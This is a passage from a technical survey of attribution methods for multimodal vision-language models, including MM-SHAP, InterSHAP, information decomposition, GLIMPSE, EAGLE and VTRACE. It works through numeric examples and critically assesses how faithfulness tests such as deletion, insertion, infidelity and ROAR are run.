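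Even when logits are available, the softmax objection applies to their joint parts. Adding −3vt to every answer's logit changes no probability, but it removes the joint part of the "glass" logit, leaving 2v + t. Applying the split to the difference between the "glass" and "wood" logits avoids this problem. Adding −3vt also doesn't affect EMAP's accuracy figures, because its additive version is the same for every answer and so doesn't change which one scores highest.

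### Inputs that repeat each other and inputs that need each other

A joint part can have opposite causes. In v + t − vt, either input is sufficient for an output of 1. In vt, both are necessary. With each input present half of the time, DIME gives:

| v | t | Either suffices: output | Joint part | Both needed: output | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
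| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The two joint terms, −vt and vt, differ only in sign, so any method that reports only the size of the interaction treats the functions alike. But removing the image from (1,1) leaves the first function's output unchanged and reduces the second's to zero. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual definition of an interaction as non-additivity covers both kinds.

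The sign of the joint part doesn't show whether the image and the text repeat each other. In the function −vt, they count against the answer only when they occur together, and neither repeats the other. Yet −vt has exactly the same joint part as "either suffices".

Comparing the model's outputs for each modality alone and for both together distinguishes these cases more directly. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) defines redundancy as similar predictions from each modality alone and from both together, and synergy as a prediction from both that differs from the prediction from either alone. At (1,1), "either suffices" outputs 1 with the image alone, 1 with the text alone and 1 with both, whereas "both needed" outputs 0, 0 and 1. This comparison takes only a few runs of the model, but it requires a way to represent a missing image or question.

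### Second-order gradients

MultiViz, the set of tools that Liang and colleagues introduced in *MULTIVIZ*, avoids the comparison sample by differentiating twice, once with respect to each modality. If f(v,t) = g₁(v) + g₂(t) + g₁₂(v,t), then

∂²f / ∂v∂t = ∂²g₁₂ / ∂v∂t

because g₁ doesn't change with t and g₂ doesn't change with v. In the small model this is 3 at every point, whatever the sample.

For a real network, the user picks a word, and the program computes the gradient of the output with respect to that word's vector. It then adds up the gradient's components and differentiates the sum with respect to all pixels or detected objects. The objects with the largest values interact most strongly with the word. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, choosing the word "birds" highlighted all the birds in the photograph. The method explains one prediction at a time and needs no mismatched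 pairs.

Liang and colleagues describe second-order gradients as necessary and sufficient for finding interactions, but this isn't true of every network. When v and t are each 0 or 1, ReLU(v + t − 1) equals vt, so it also requires both inputs. Yet its second-order gradient is zero everywhere except along the edge between its two flat pieces, where it doesn't exist. Networks with smooth activation functions avoid this extreme case, but their second-order gradients still describe only tiny changes around one input. Adding up the components of the word's gradient can also cancel large effects. And because MultiViz ranks objects by magnitude, it doesn't distinguish redundant inputs from inputs that have an effect only in combination.

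The tools did help find a real bug. LXMERT was right on only 5.5% of the questions for which "blue" was the correct answer or the model's answer, and its mistakes on them made up 8.8% of all its errors. The displays suggested that the model often linked the question to the right object but then failed to name the colour. Liang and colleagues later found that the image-processing code in the widely used Hugging Face version of LXMERT swapped the red and blue channels. The decisive clue came from another MultiViz display, which showed that two of the neurons most active on wrong answers responded to questions about colour. The interaction maps mainly helped rule out a failure to connect the image with the question.

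### Shapley shares for each modality

Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP measures how much of a prediction comes from each modality, without separating out their interaction. It estimates a Shapley value φ for every word and image patch, then adds up the absolute values within each modality. The text share is

T = Σ_text |φ| / (Σ_text |φ| + Σ_image |φ|)

and the image has the rest. In the small model the Shapley values at (1,1) are 3.5 and 2.5, so the image's share is 58% and the text's is 42%.

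Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to replace tests that remove a modality and measure the fall in accuracy. Such a test assigns the image no importance when a model uses it but answers wrongly, because accuracy on that question is zero with or without the image. The image also seems irrelevant when a model correctly labels an image and caption as mismatched, because the model gives the same label without the image.

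Computing exact Shapley values would require running the model on every possible set of words and patches, about a trillion runs for an input with 40 of them. MM-SHAP instead draws 81 random sets, replacing hidden words with a mask token and hidden patches with zeros. These estimates are rough for a single prediction, and Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many sets for their individual examples. Although the shares are defined for each prediction, their errors tend to average out over a dataset.

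They asked three models whether a caption fitted a photograph, and found these average text shares:

| Model | Matching caption | Random caption |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned for image retrieval | 63.4% | 54.3% |

Whether LXMERT relies more on the image or the text depends on the input. Its image and text shares also varied between individual cases, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Parcalabescu and Frank nevertheless side with an earlier study that found LXMERT relies mainly on images, and against one that found it relies mainly on text. They cite an average text share of 41.9% on tests with captions, but they measured 51.5% on VQA. At least part of the disagreement between the earlier studies may come from comparing results on different tasks.

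Because the shares are computed from absolute values, they can also change with the size of the patches. Suppose two patches have Shapley values of 3 and −2 and the text has a value of 1. The image's share is then 5/6, or 83%. If one larger patch covers the same area and has a value of 1, the share is 50%. MM-SHAP uses more, smaller patches for longer texts, which keeps the numbers of words and patches similar but makes patch size vary between examples.

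### The Shapley interaction index

InterSHAP gives the interaction its own share. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (2025), treat each modality as a player and compute the Shapley interaction index, which for two modalities is

φ_vt = ½ [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]

For the small model this is ½(6 − 2 − 1 + 0) = 1.5. The index appears twice, once for image with text and once for text with image, so the interaction totals 3, the same as the second-order gradient. Subtracting 1.5 from each modality's Shapley value leaves 2 for the image and 1 for the text, which are their coefficients in the formula. InterSHAP is the interaction's share of the sum of absolute values, which here is 3 out of 6, or 50%.

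Wenderoth and colleagues first tested InterSHAP on artificial data, with small networks that each received two vectors. The score was 98.0% when the label depended on the exclusive-or of the two vectors, so that neither was informative alone, and 0.2% when one vector held all the information. On random data with no useful information it was 57.8%, because InterSHAP measures how a network combines its inputs, not whether combining them helps.

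On data in which both vectors held the same information, the InterSHAP score was 38.6%, which is hard to interpret. InterSHAP does distinguish the case where either input suffices (33%) from the case where both are needed (100%). But v + t + vt, in which each input strengthens the other, also scores 33%, because InterSHAP ignores the sign of the interaction.

The split also depends on whether it is computed from logits or probabilities. Wenderoth and colleagues use probabilities, and softmax can create an interaction that the logits don't have. Suppose the only possible answers are "glass" and "wood", and the logit for "glass" is higher by 3v + 3t. The probability of "glass" is then 0.50 with neither input, 0.95 with one and 0.998 with both. The second input adds little because the probability is already close to 1, so InterSHAP gives an interaction of 31% even though the logits are additive.

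InterSHAP can explain a single prediction or a whole dataset. For a dataset, it averages the signed values before taking absolute values, so positive and negative interactions in different cases can cancel. Scores for single predictions are noisier. On the exclusive-or data, they averaged 85.8% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points, while the score for the whole dataset was 98.0%.

A medical example shows why a score that doesn't depend on accuracy can be useful. A network classified blood-forming cells from their RNA and proteins, and removing the interactions with EMAP did not reduce its accuracy. The InterSHAP score was only 1.9% overall, but the network relied largely on interactions for two rare cell types. Together these made up 460 of the 7,132 cells, too few to affect overall accuracy much.

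InterSHAP scores only whole modalities, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of modalities but doesn't depend on the number of words or patches. It therefore can't show which part of a photograph interacts with a question. Its reliability beyond two modalities is uncertain. On exclusive-or data, the score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues think the data and the networks' lower accuracy are the likely causes, but they can't rule out a fault in the measure. They didn't test any models that take both images and text.

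### Decomposing information instead of outputs

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two inputs provide about a target, measured in bits. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) describes its four parts as redundancy, which is common to both inputs, uniqueness, which each input has separately, and synergy, which emerges only when one considers both together. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) relates them by

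R + U₁ = I(X₁; Y)

R + U₂ = I(X₂; Y)

U₁ + S = I(X₁; Y | X₂)

I(X₁; Y) is the mutual information between the first input and the target, which measures how much knowing that input reduces uncertainty about the target. I(X₁; Y | X₂) measures the same reduction when the second input is already known. Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the split also depends on how one defines redundancy or synergy, and researchers have proposed several definitions. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* considers every distribution that preserves each input's own relation to the target. It finds the one in which the two inputs together provide the least information about the target, and defines synergy as the information they actually provide together minus this minimum.

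Redundancy and synergy seem to offer the distinction that a joint part lacks, but they mean something slightly different. For "both needed", with independent inputs that are each present half of the time, *Multivariate information measures* (2011) finds 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy. An older measure, interaction information, gives only the difference, 0.19 bits, and so hides the redundancy. "Either suffices" has the same redundancy and synergy as "both needed", because it is the same function with presence and absence swapped.

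The result also depends on which inputs occur together. If the image evidence and the text evidence are both present half the time and both absent the other half, both functions have 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. The decomposition therefore describes information in a set of cases and doesn't determine what the model would do if one input were missing.

Amit and colleagues apply the decomposition to a model's internal vectors for the image, the text and the output. They sort the vectors into clusters, treat each cluster as a discrete value and estimate the four parts from how often the values occur together. They score each modality by dividing its unique information by the total for both. On VQA, the text's share ranged from 53.6% to 60.9% across four models. In the version published in 2026, they report a persistent imbalance between modalities across six models and six benchmarks,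 which they attribute to low synergy.

The score leaves out redundancy and synergy, so it can break down when these make up all the information. In "both needed", neither input has unique information under their definition, and the score is 0 divided by 0. The same problem affects one of their checks. They set the output to the sum or the product of two independent random numbers and took shares of about 50% as confirmation that the score works. But the two numbers have the same relation to the output, so neither has unique information by their definition. The 50% therefore seems to be a ratio of two estimation errors.

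When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text's share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%. Shuffling the words instead raised it to 61.2%, and adding noise to the images raised the image's share from 42.6% to 44.9%. So a high share is weak evidence that a model uses a modality's content well.

Mutual information is an average over many cases, so this method describes a dataset and doesn't explain why a model answered "glass" to one question. Amit and colleagues mention contributions per sample in one passage, but their abstract describes scores for layers and datasets. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) describes measuring redundancy, uniqueness and synergy in individual cases as an open issue and proposes an estimator.

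## How is an answer that is generated word by word attributed?

LXMERT picks an answer from a list, so it has one logit to explain. A newer vision-language model might write "The tabletop is transparent, so the table is made of glass", and it computes new logits for every token of that sentence. One can explain a single word, such as "glass", or the whole response through its probability,

p(y) = ∏ p(y_t | image, question, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

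where y_t is the t-th generated token. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so a gradient method can score an input for the whole response by adding up its scores for the individual tokens.

Each factor also depends on the words the model has already written, which are now inputs like the question. Suppose "glass" has a probability of 95% with the photograph, and 93% if we remove the photograph but keep the model's earlier words, "The tabletop is transparent". The photograph's direct effect on "glass" is then 2 percentage points. Its total effect also includes its influence on the earlier words, and may decide the answer. Without the photograph, the model might have begun with "Most tables are wooden" and answered "wood".

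Learned word patterns also complicate attribution. After "a plate, a knife and a", the word "fork" is likely whether or not the image shows one, so a model can name an object correctly without having used the part of the image that shows it.

### One map for a whole response

*GLIMPSE* extends Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention to written answers, with one backward pass from the logit of each generated token. It doesn't average heads equally, but gives more weight to heads that attend strongly where the gradient is positive. It also weights each layer by

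α_ℓ = g_ℓ · s_ℓ / Σ_k g_k · s_k

where g_ℓ is the total size of the layer's attention gradients and s_ℓ is a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The second factor is a design choice in favour of later layers, on the assumption that they hold more of the meaning.

This produces one map per generated token. To combine the image maps, the method gives token t the weight

β_t = p_t · a_t / Σ_k p_k · a_k

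where p_t is the token's probability and a_t is its average relevance to the words of the prompt. If "glass" has a probability of 0.9 and a prompt relevance of 0.4, and "shiny" has 0.3 and 0.2, the products are 0.36 and 0.06. The map for "glass" then gets 86% of the weight. A second map, over the words of the prompt, uses each token's relevance to the image in place of a_t.

The weighting is meant to stop uninformative words and invented details from diluting the map, but it can make a response look better grounded than it is. If the model mentions a vase that isn't there and assigns the phrase a low probability, the phrase gets little weight, and the combined map mostly shows the evidence for the rest of the answer. Tracing the source of "vase" requires a separate map for that word. A high probability is also weak evidence that a word depends on the image, because learned language patterns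 can make a word nearly certain.

On VQA-HAT, a dataset that records where people looked while answering questions about images, *GLIMPSE* reports a rank correlation with human attention more than 46% higher than that of earlier methods. This result concerns the plausibility of the attributions. The method takes fairly little compute for a short answer, but a 500-token chain of reasoning needs 500 backward passes.

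### Reading words off the image positions

A faster approach uses the vectors that the language model computes at the image positions. The model normally turns only the vector at the last position into logits for the next word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, apply the same output weights to every image position:

A_t = [F · w_t]₊

F holds the vectors at the image positions, w_t is the output weight vector for word t, and the brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. A patch is bright on the map for "fork" if its vector would give "fork" a high logit.

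Li and colleagues found that these maps interfere with each other. In one caption, the map for "fork" was also bright over the plate, which the caption had mentioned earlier. To correct this, they average the maps of all earlier words, weighted by how strongly each word is related to the current one, and subtract a multiple of that average. If A_t is the current word's map and E is the average, the corrected map is A_t − sE, where s minimizes the sum of squared differences between A_t and sE. Suppose the "fork" map has values of 4 on the plate and 3 on the fork, and E has values of 2 and 0. The best s is 2, which leaves 0 on the plate and 3 on the fork. A filter then removes isolated bright patches.

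The maps show what each image position has in common with a word, which may differ from what the model used to choose that word. The output weights apply to the vectors after the last layer, but the model doesn't use those vectors at the image positions to generate any later token, so overwriting them all wouldn't change the answer. In a causal model that receives the image first, the uncorrected map for "fork" is the same for every question, because the image positions can't attend to later text. The context enters only through the subtraction, which is part of the explanation method, not the model.

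Li and colleagues measured plausibility, arguing that removing parts of the input changes the text the model generates and so invalidates faithfulness tests. One can avoid that problem, at least for measuring direct effects, by keeping the original response and computing its probability under the model after each removal. Their measures reward maps that match annotated objects for nouns and stay dark for words such as "is" and "the". The second requirement is questionable, because the choice between "is" and "are" can depend on how many objects are in the image. *GLIMPSE* keeps such words in its combined map because they can be decisive in generation and often have clean maps.

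### Searching for the regions that matter

EAGLE, a method that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced, needs no gradients or attention weights. It divides the image into about 64 regions of similar pixels and runs the model with different sets of regions visible, always with the original response in place. It scores a set S by adding two quantities over the chosen words:

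insight(S) = Σ_t p(y_t | only S visible)

necessity(S) = Σ_t (1 − p(y_t | everything except S visible))

The first score is high if the regions are enough to produce the words, and the second is high if the words become unlikely without them. EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the total of the two scores. The order in which it adds regions is their ranking, and the change in the total at each step determines how bright the added region is on the map.

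Adding the insight and necessity scores helps when evidence is redundant, a case where occlusion fails. If either the tabletop or the bottle alone is enough to raise the probability of "glass" from 0 to 1, each has an insight score of 1 and a necessity score of 0. If both are needed, each has an insight score of 0 and a necessity score of 1. In either case, each object totals 1 and ranks above the wall, which scores 0 on both measures.

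#### Visual evidence or language habit

The same runs help to show whether a word depends on the image at all. The obvious test compares the word's probability with and without the image, but Chen and colleagues point out that the probability can rise and then fall as more regions appear, so the two ends may look the same. They therefore follow the probability along the whole sequence and score word t by

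I_t = Σ_r (p_t(r) − min_j p_t(j))

where p_t(r) is the word's probability with the first r regions visible. A word with a constant probability scores 0, which suggests that language habits supplied it.

The algorithm in the paper's supplement uses a different formula, which adds up how far each probability is below the maximum instead of how far it is above the minimum. The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two words. If the probability of one word goes from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first of four steps, the formula above gives 2.4 and the supplement's gives 0.8. For a word that reaches 0.9 only at the last step, the values are 0.8 and 2.4. Both formulas give 0 for a constant probability.

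Even that score can mislead when earlier words are fixed. One example caption from Chen and colleagues is "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves." Once the model has written "banana tree with green", it hardly needs the photograph to continue with "bananas". A low score for "bananas" would correctly show little direct use of the image, but the model presumably needed the image to write "banana" earlier.

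#### How well the search works

For individual object words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with three other methods. LLaVA-CAM adapts a relative of Grad-CAM to generated tokens, and IGOS++ uses gradients to optimise a mask over the image. "Hits" are cases in which the highest-scoring point fell inside the box around the object:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Hits | Time |
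|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 21.8% | 25 s |
| IGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67.3% | 53 s |
| Token Activation Map | 0.577 | 0.317 | 53.7% | 5 s |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 77.9% | 436 s |

EAGLE's lead is very large, but its search directly maximises what the insertion and deletion tests measure. On whole captions, using the insight score alone gave 0.698 for insertion and 0.525 for deletion, while using the necessity score alone gave 0.618 and 0.461. The insight score therefore mainly helps with insertion, and the necessity score with deletion. The hits are independent of the objective, but they measure plausibility.

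Token Activation Map did well for a method that takes five seconds. But on the older LLaVA-1.5, its hits fell to 18.2%, and its insertion score of 0.386 was lower than those of both gradient methods. Image positions can evidently be read as words much better in some models than in others.

EAGLE's advantage was much smaller on whole answers to questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its insertion score was 0.782, compared with 0.751 for the next-best method. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the many words in such answers that come from reasoning and language habits.

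The method's main drawback is speed. Ranking 64 regions requires scoring 2,080 sets, with two model runs per set, and took 3 to 13 minutes per response, depending on the model and task. The method used at most 18 GB of memory, while IGOS++ needed up to 97 GB.

Greedy selection can also miss evidence that works only in combination. Suppose the answer needs either regions A and B or regions C and D. No region is sufficient alone, and removing any one leaves the other pair intact, so all four score 0 at the first step, just like the background. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which samples whole sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the best-scoring sets, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. Starting a greedy search from TRACE's result raised insertion on POPE only from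 0.931 to 0.935 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so missed combinations don't seem to have been a serious problem on those yes-no questions.

Both groups also used their searches to explain false answers about which objects are in a picture, by looking for regions that supported the correct answer or whose removal restored it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, InternVL3.5 failed to detect a spoon that was partly behind a fork, but detected it once they hid the head of the fork. Gu and colleagues corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-1.5, using one masked image for each. These results show that some mask usually corrects the answer, but a search that tries many masks and is given the right answer may also find one that works for an unrelated reason. The fork example is more convincing because the overlap offers an independent explanation for the error.

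### Tracing evidence through the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, much of the visual evidence reaches the answer through the reasoning text, but that text doesn't reliably show what the model used. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to compare pairs of photographs that differed in small edits. On pairs with one edit, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 5.0% of easy cases and 22.8% of hard ones when asked both whether the photographs were the same and whether they were different. Several open models contradicted themselves less on hard pairs, perhaps because a model that misses the difference can answer both questions consistently. In some cases, attention fell on the edited object but the text described it incorrectly.

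VTRACE therefore follows contributions between token positions and does not use the meaning of the words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from September, describes how the method scores every pair of tokens, adds up all paths from input to output, and rescales the image scores against the text scores.

#### Scoring pairs of tokens

In each layer, attention adds an update Δ_j to the vector of token j. Token i's part of that update is its attention weight α_ji multiplied by f_i, its value vector after the head's output transformation. VTRACE first subtracts from f_i the mean over all input tokens of the same modality, which gives f̃_i. It then measures how far the remaining contribution points in the direction of the update:

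W_ij = (1/L) Σ_ℓ [ Σ_h α_ji · ⟨f̃_i, Δ_j⟩ ]₊ / ‖Δ_j‖

The sums run over the L layers and the heads h in each layer, and ⟨f̃_i, Δ_j⟩ is a dot product. Unlike rollout, this includes the value vectors. It still omits the feed-forward layers and the logit, so it can't separate evidence for "glass" from evidence for "wood" at the same position.

Suppose the value vectors of three patches have components of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6 in the direction of the update. Their mean is 1.2, so subtracting it leaves −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4, and only the third patch gets a positive score. The subtraction removes what all patches share and leaves what is specific to each, but sometimes the shared part is the evidence. If a photograph shows nothing but snow and the question is about the colour, subtracting the mean removes most of what supports "white".

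#### Adding up the paths

A patch can contribute to the answer directly or through other tokens, such as words in the reasoning. Suppose its direct score is 0.1, its score on one reasoning word is 0.5, and that word's score on the answer is 0.8. The indirect path adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the patch's total score is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

With n tokens between the patch and the answer there are 2ⁿ possible paths, over a billion for 30 tokens. VTRACE adds them all with one matrix calculation. If Ŵ is W divided by its largest entry, the entries of Ŵ² are the sums over all two-step paths, those of Ŵ³ over all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

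R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

The series ends because a token can contribute only to later tokens, so a path through T tokens has at most T − 1 steps. The number γ sets the discount for longer paths and is 1 by default, which means no discount. With γ = 0.5, the example would give 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, an officer's cap is visual evidence for the response. Direct scores rank the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and summing all paths raises it to 2nd, because many weak contributions pass through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The example illustrates what a direct score can miss, though nobody knows the cap's correct rank.

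R has the same drift to early tokens as rollout. If every token had a score of w on every later token, a token separated from the answer by n others would get

w(1 + w)ⁿ

With w = 0.01, this is 0.011 for 10 tokens in between and 1.45 for 500, simply because there are more paths. VTRACE's final score for token r counters the drift:

u_r = (1 + In_r) · Out_r

Out_r is the total from token r to the chosen output tokens, and In_r is the total that reaches r from all earlier tokens. In this uniform case, one factor grows with position exactly as fast as the other shrinks, so all input tokens score the same. The drawback is that a patch gets credit for anything it passes on from earlier tokens, and several tokens can get credit for the same path, so the scores aren't shares of the output.

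#### Rescaling image against text

To compare patches with words, VTRACE measures how much the log-probability of the original response drops when padding replaces the image, the text or both. It splits the joint drop with the Shapley value for two players. If the drops are 1 for the image, 4 for the text and 6 for both, then

image: ½(1 + 6 − 4) = 1.5

text: ½(4 + 6 − 1) = 4.5

so the image gets 1.5 of 6, or 25%. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that their total is 25% of the whole. If the patches add up to 2 and the words to 18, the factor is 3, which makes the totals 6 and 18. The order within each modality stays the same. If either modality's Shapley value is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores alone.

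### Why words outrank patches

The model correctly counted two dogs in one test image, but neither of two earlier methods, IFR and FlashTrace, ranked any image patch among its ten highest-scoring inputs. Those inputs were answer options, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE ranked seven image patches in its top ten.

Distance is one reason for the imbalance. On average, 22% of a generated token's direct score in VTRACE goes to the token just before it, and 58% to the last 20 tokens. The image is usually hundreds of tokens away and gets 0.7% of the answer's direct score. Its share rises to 1.6% when paths of up to two steps are counted, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. These are shares of R, which does not include the factor that counters the drift, so part of the rise may come from the image's early position.

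An image also has many more tokens than a short question. If 176 patches share 25% of the total and 20 words share 75%, the average patch gets 0.14% and the average word 3.75%. Even if the split between the modalities were correct, most patches would score lower than most words.

The text sometimes matters more than the image, because later words may need the image very little once the reasoning has described the relevant object. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image declined steadily as it reasoned, which they interpret as a loss of visual information. The decline could also mean that the model had already put the information into words. A ranking with few image patches at the top may therefore be correct, and only removing the inputs can show whether it is.

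### How VTRACE compares

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven methods on six benchmarks of visual reasoning. They generated one response per question with Qwen3-VL-8B, kept it fixed, and removed or restored the inputs in up to 20 steps. Removal meant blurring image patches and replacing question words with padding. At each step they measured the average probability of the response's tokens (a geometric mean) and rescaled the curve to run between 0 and 1. For patches and words ranked together, the areas for insertion and deletion were:

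| Benchmark | Rollout | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.501 / 0.273 | 0.529 / 0.219 | 0.554 / 0.204 | 0.581 / 0.180 |
| MathVista | 0.501 / 0.331 | 0.512 / 0.274 | 0.574 / 0.241 | 0.647 / 0.178 |
| MMMU | 0.604 / 0.241 | 0.615 / 0.191 | 0.629 / 0.178 | 0.660 / 0.159 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.554 / 0.269 | 0.559 / 0.229 | 0.584 / 0.212 | 0.619 / 0.181 |
| MathVerse | 0.513 / 0.342 | 0.547 / 0.274 | 0.568 / 0.241 | 0.606 / 0.187 |
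| VisualPuzzles | 0.523 / 0.283 | 0.529 / 0.255 | 0.530 / 0.268 | 0.571 / 0.207 |

In each cell, a higher first number and a lower second number are better. VTRACE did better than FlashTrace, ReAGent, HETA, FlowTracer and IFR on every benchmark. FlashTrace, which follows contributions through a limited number of reasoning steps, was usually second.

Rollout did surprisingly well on image patches alone. Its insertion area, averaged over the six benchmarks, was 0.584, almost the same as AttnLRP's 0.585, while VTRACE had 0.636. On deletion, where lower is better, AttnLRP clearly beat rollout, with 0.376 against 0.414, and VTRACE had 0.338. AttnLRP's more careful rules for passing relevance through attention therefore helped mainly in finding patches whose removal hurts the answer.

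Adding up the paths accounts for most of VTRACE's advantage. Without this step, joint insertion fell from 0.610 to 0.470 and deletion rose from 0.187 to 0.273. Insertion and deletion were 0.599 and 0.200 without subtracting the mean, and 0.602 and 0.200 without rescaling. The rescaling uses the same kind of measurement as the tests, which favors VTRACE, but evidently only slightly. Adding up the paths also improved IFR, so the benefit isn't specific to VTRACE's own pair scores.

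VTRACE also led in most comparisons on three other models. One exception was on InternVL3.5-8B, where rollout had a better insertion area for the image patches of VisualPuzzles, at 0.622 compared with 0.617. The seven methods did not include *GLIMPSE*, Token Activation Map or EAGLE, which is a larger gap in the evidence. EAGLE would be hard to beat on image patches because it searches for the regions that do best on these tests. VTRACE is faster than EAGLE, however, and took a median of 0.26 seconds to explain a whole response, because it computes the matrix of pair scores once and can use it for every word.

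### Do summed path scores measure causal influence?

The deletion and insertion results are evidence that VTRACE's ranking predicts what happens when inputs are removed, but the sizes of its scores are less accurate. A stricter version of the test compares the share of the total score restored so far with the share of the response's probability recovered, and subtracts the gap between them. On MMStar, this lowered VTRACE's joint insertion area from 0.581 to 0.397, so the average gap was at least 0.18.

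The paths are harder to interpret causally, partly because VTRACE averages the pair scores over layers before multiplying them. Suppose the cap contributes to the token "badge" only in layer 30, and "badge" contributes to the answer only in layer 5. The product of the two scores is positive, even though the token cannot pass on in layer 5 what it receives in layer 30. More than half of all pairs of layers are in the wrong order for a two-step path, and about five sixths of all triples are in the wrong order for a three-step path.

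Information from late layers can get back to early ones only through the next word, which the late layers determine and which then enters the first layer as a new input. In this way, the cap could lead the model to write "badge" and then use the word. VTRACE does not account for how each word is chosen. It measures only what attention moves between positions after all the words are in place.

The result also depends on the largest entry in the matrix, because VTRACE divides by it. In the worked example, the patch with an indirect path scored 0.5, so it would rank above a patch with only a direct score of 0.35. If an unrelated pair of tokens had a score twice the previous maximum, all other entries would be halved. The first patch would then score 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.15 and the second 0.175, which reverses their order even though neither patch's role has changed. Also, because W contains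 no negative entries, a path that works against the answer can't cancel one that supports it.

The tests can't establish whether the paths are real, because they keep the response fixed. They show that "badge" becomes less likely without the cap, but not whether the model would then have reasoned to a different answer. Yuan and colleagues also note that VTRACE can miss important regions that the reasoning text doesn't clearly reflect.

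One could check this directly by blurring the cap, letting the model write new reasoning, and seeing whether the answer changes. One could then leave the cap visible, replace "badge" and "wearing" with neutral words, and measure the probability of the original answer. If the cap's influence passes through those words, that probability should fall, and blurring the cap as well should change it little further.

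## How can one test whether an attribution is right?

Nobody knows how much the tabletop contributed to LXMERT's answer "glass", so there are no correct scores to compare an attribution with. Tests on real models therefore check something that should follow if the scores are right, for example that the output drops when the highest-scoring regions are removed. A method can do well on one such test and badly on another.

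### What deletion and insertion leave uncertain

Deletion and insertion tests come closest to a direct check because they rerun the model. But halfway through a deletion test, the model receives a photograph with many regions missing, unlike anything in its training data. If "glass" becomes less likely, the missing regions may have been evidence for it, or the model may perform poorly on any image with missing regions.

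Zimmermann and Loho included a random ranking in their pixel-removal test on VGG-16, where higher is better, and it scored 0.203. Integrated Gradients did better, but occlusion scored only 0.130. This is surprising because occlusion ranks regions by how much the output changes when they are removed. The random ranking may have done better because it scatters holes over the whole image and disrupts the network everywhere, while occlusion removes a few compact areas. The variant of Zimmermann and Loho's method that was best at locating the labelled object also did worse than the random ranking.

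The result also depends on the filler, which replaces a removed region. Suppose a bright tabletop and a dark bottle each raise the logit for "glass" by 1. Painting regions black removes the evidence from the tabletop but leaves the bottle as dark as before. Painting them white does the opposite. So a method that ranks the tabletop first scores better than one that ranks the bottle first when the filler is black, and worse when it is white. Blurring keeps a region's average colour, so it removes little of the evidence for a question about colour.

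Deletion and insertion also ignore the sizes of the scores. A measure called infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Yeh and colleagues, does take them into account:

INFD = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here φ is the list of scores, I is a randomly chosen change to the input x, and E is the average over such changes. The product I·φ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop.

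In the small model f(v,t) = 2v + t + 3vt, removing the image from (1,1) lowers the output by 5, removing the text lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 6. If an infidelity test uses these three removals equally often, occlusion's scores of 5 and 4 have an average squared error of 3, and Integrated Gradients' scores of 3.5 and 2.5 have an error of 1.5. The best possible scores are 4 and 3, with an error of 1. If the test removes only one input at a time, occlusion's scores have no error. So which method does better on infidelity depends on which removals the tester chooses.

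### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), proposed by Hooker and colleagues, addresses the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, one removes the highest-scoring part of every image in a dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy, then does the same with randomly chosen parts. If the attribution found important regions, accuracy should fall much further than it does with random removal. Since the new model saw holes during training, the holes alone no longer explain the drop.

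But the retrained model can learn to use evidence that the original model ignored. Suppose every photograph with the answer "glass" shows both a glass tabletop and a glass bottle, and the original model uses only the tabletop. If the attribution is faithful, ROAR removes the tabletop. The retrained model then learns to recognise the bottle, accuracy stays the same, and the attribution looks no better than a random one. ROAR measures whether the rest of the image can replace the removed pixels, not whether the original model relied on them. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer, for example if the attribution map follows the outline of a bottle.

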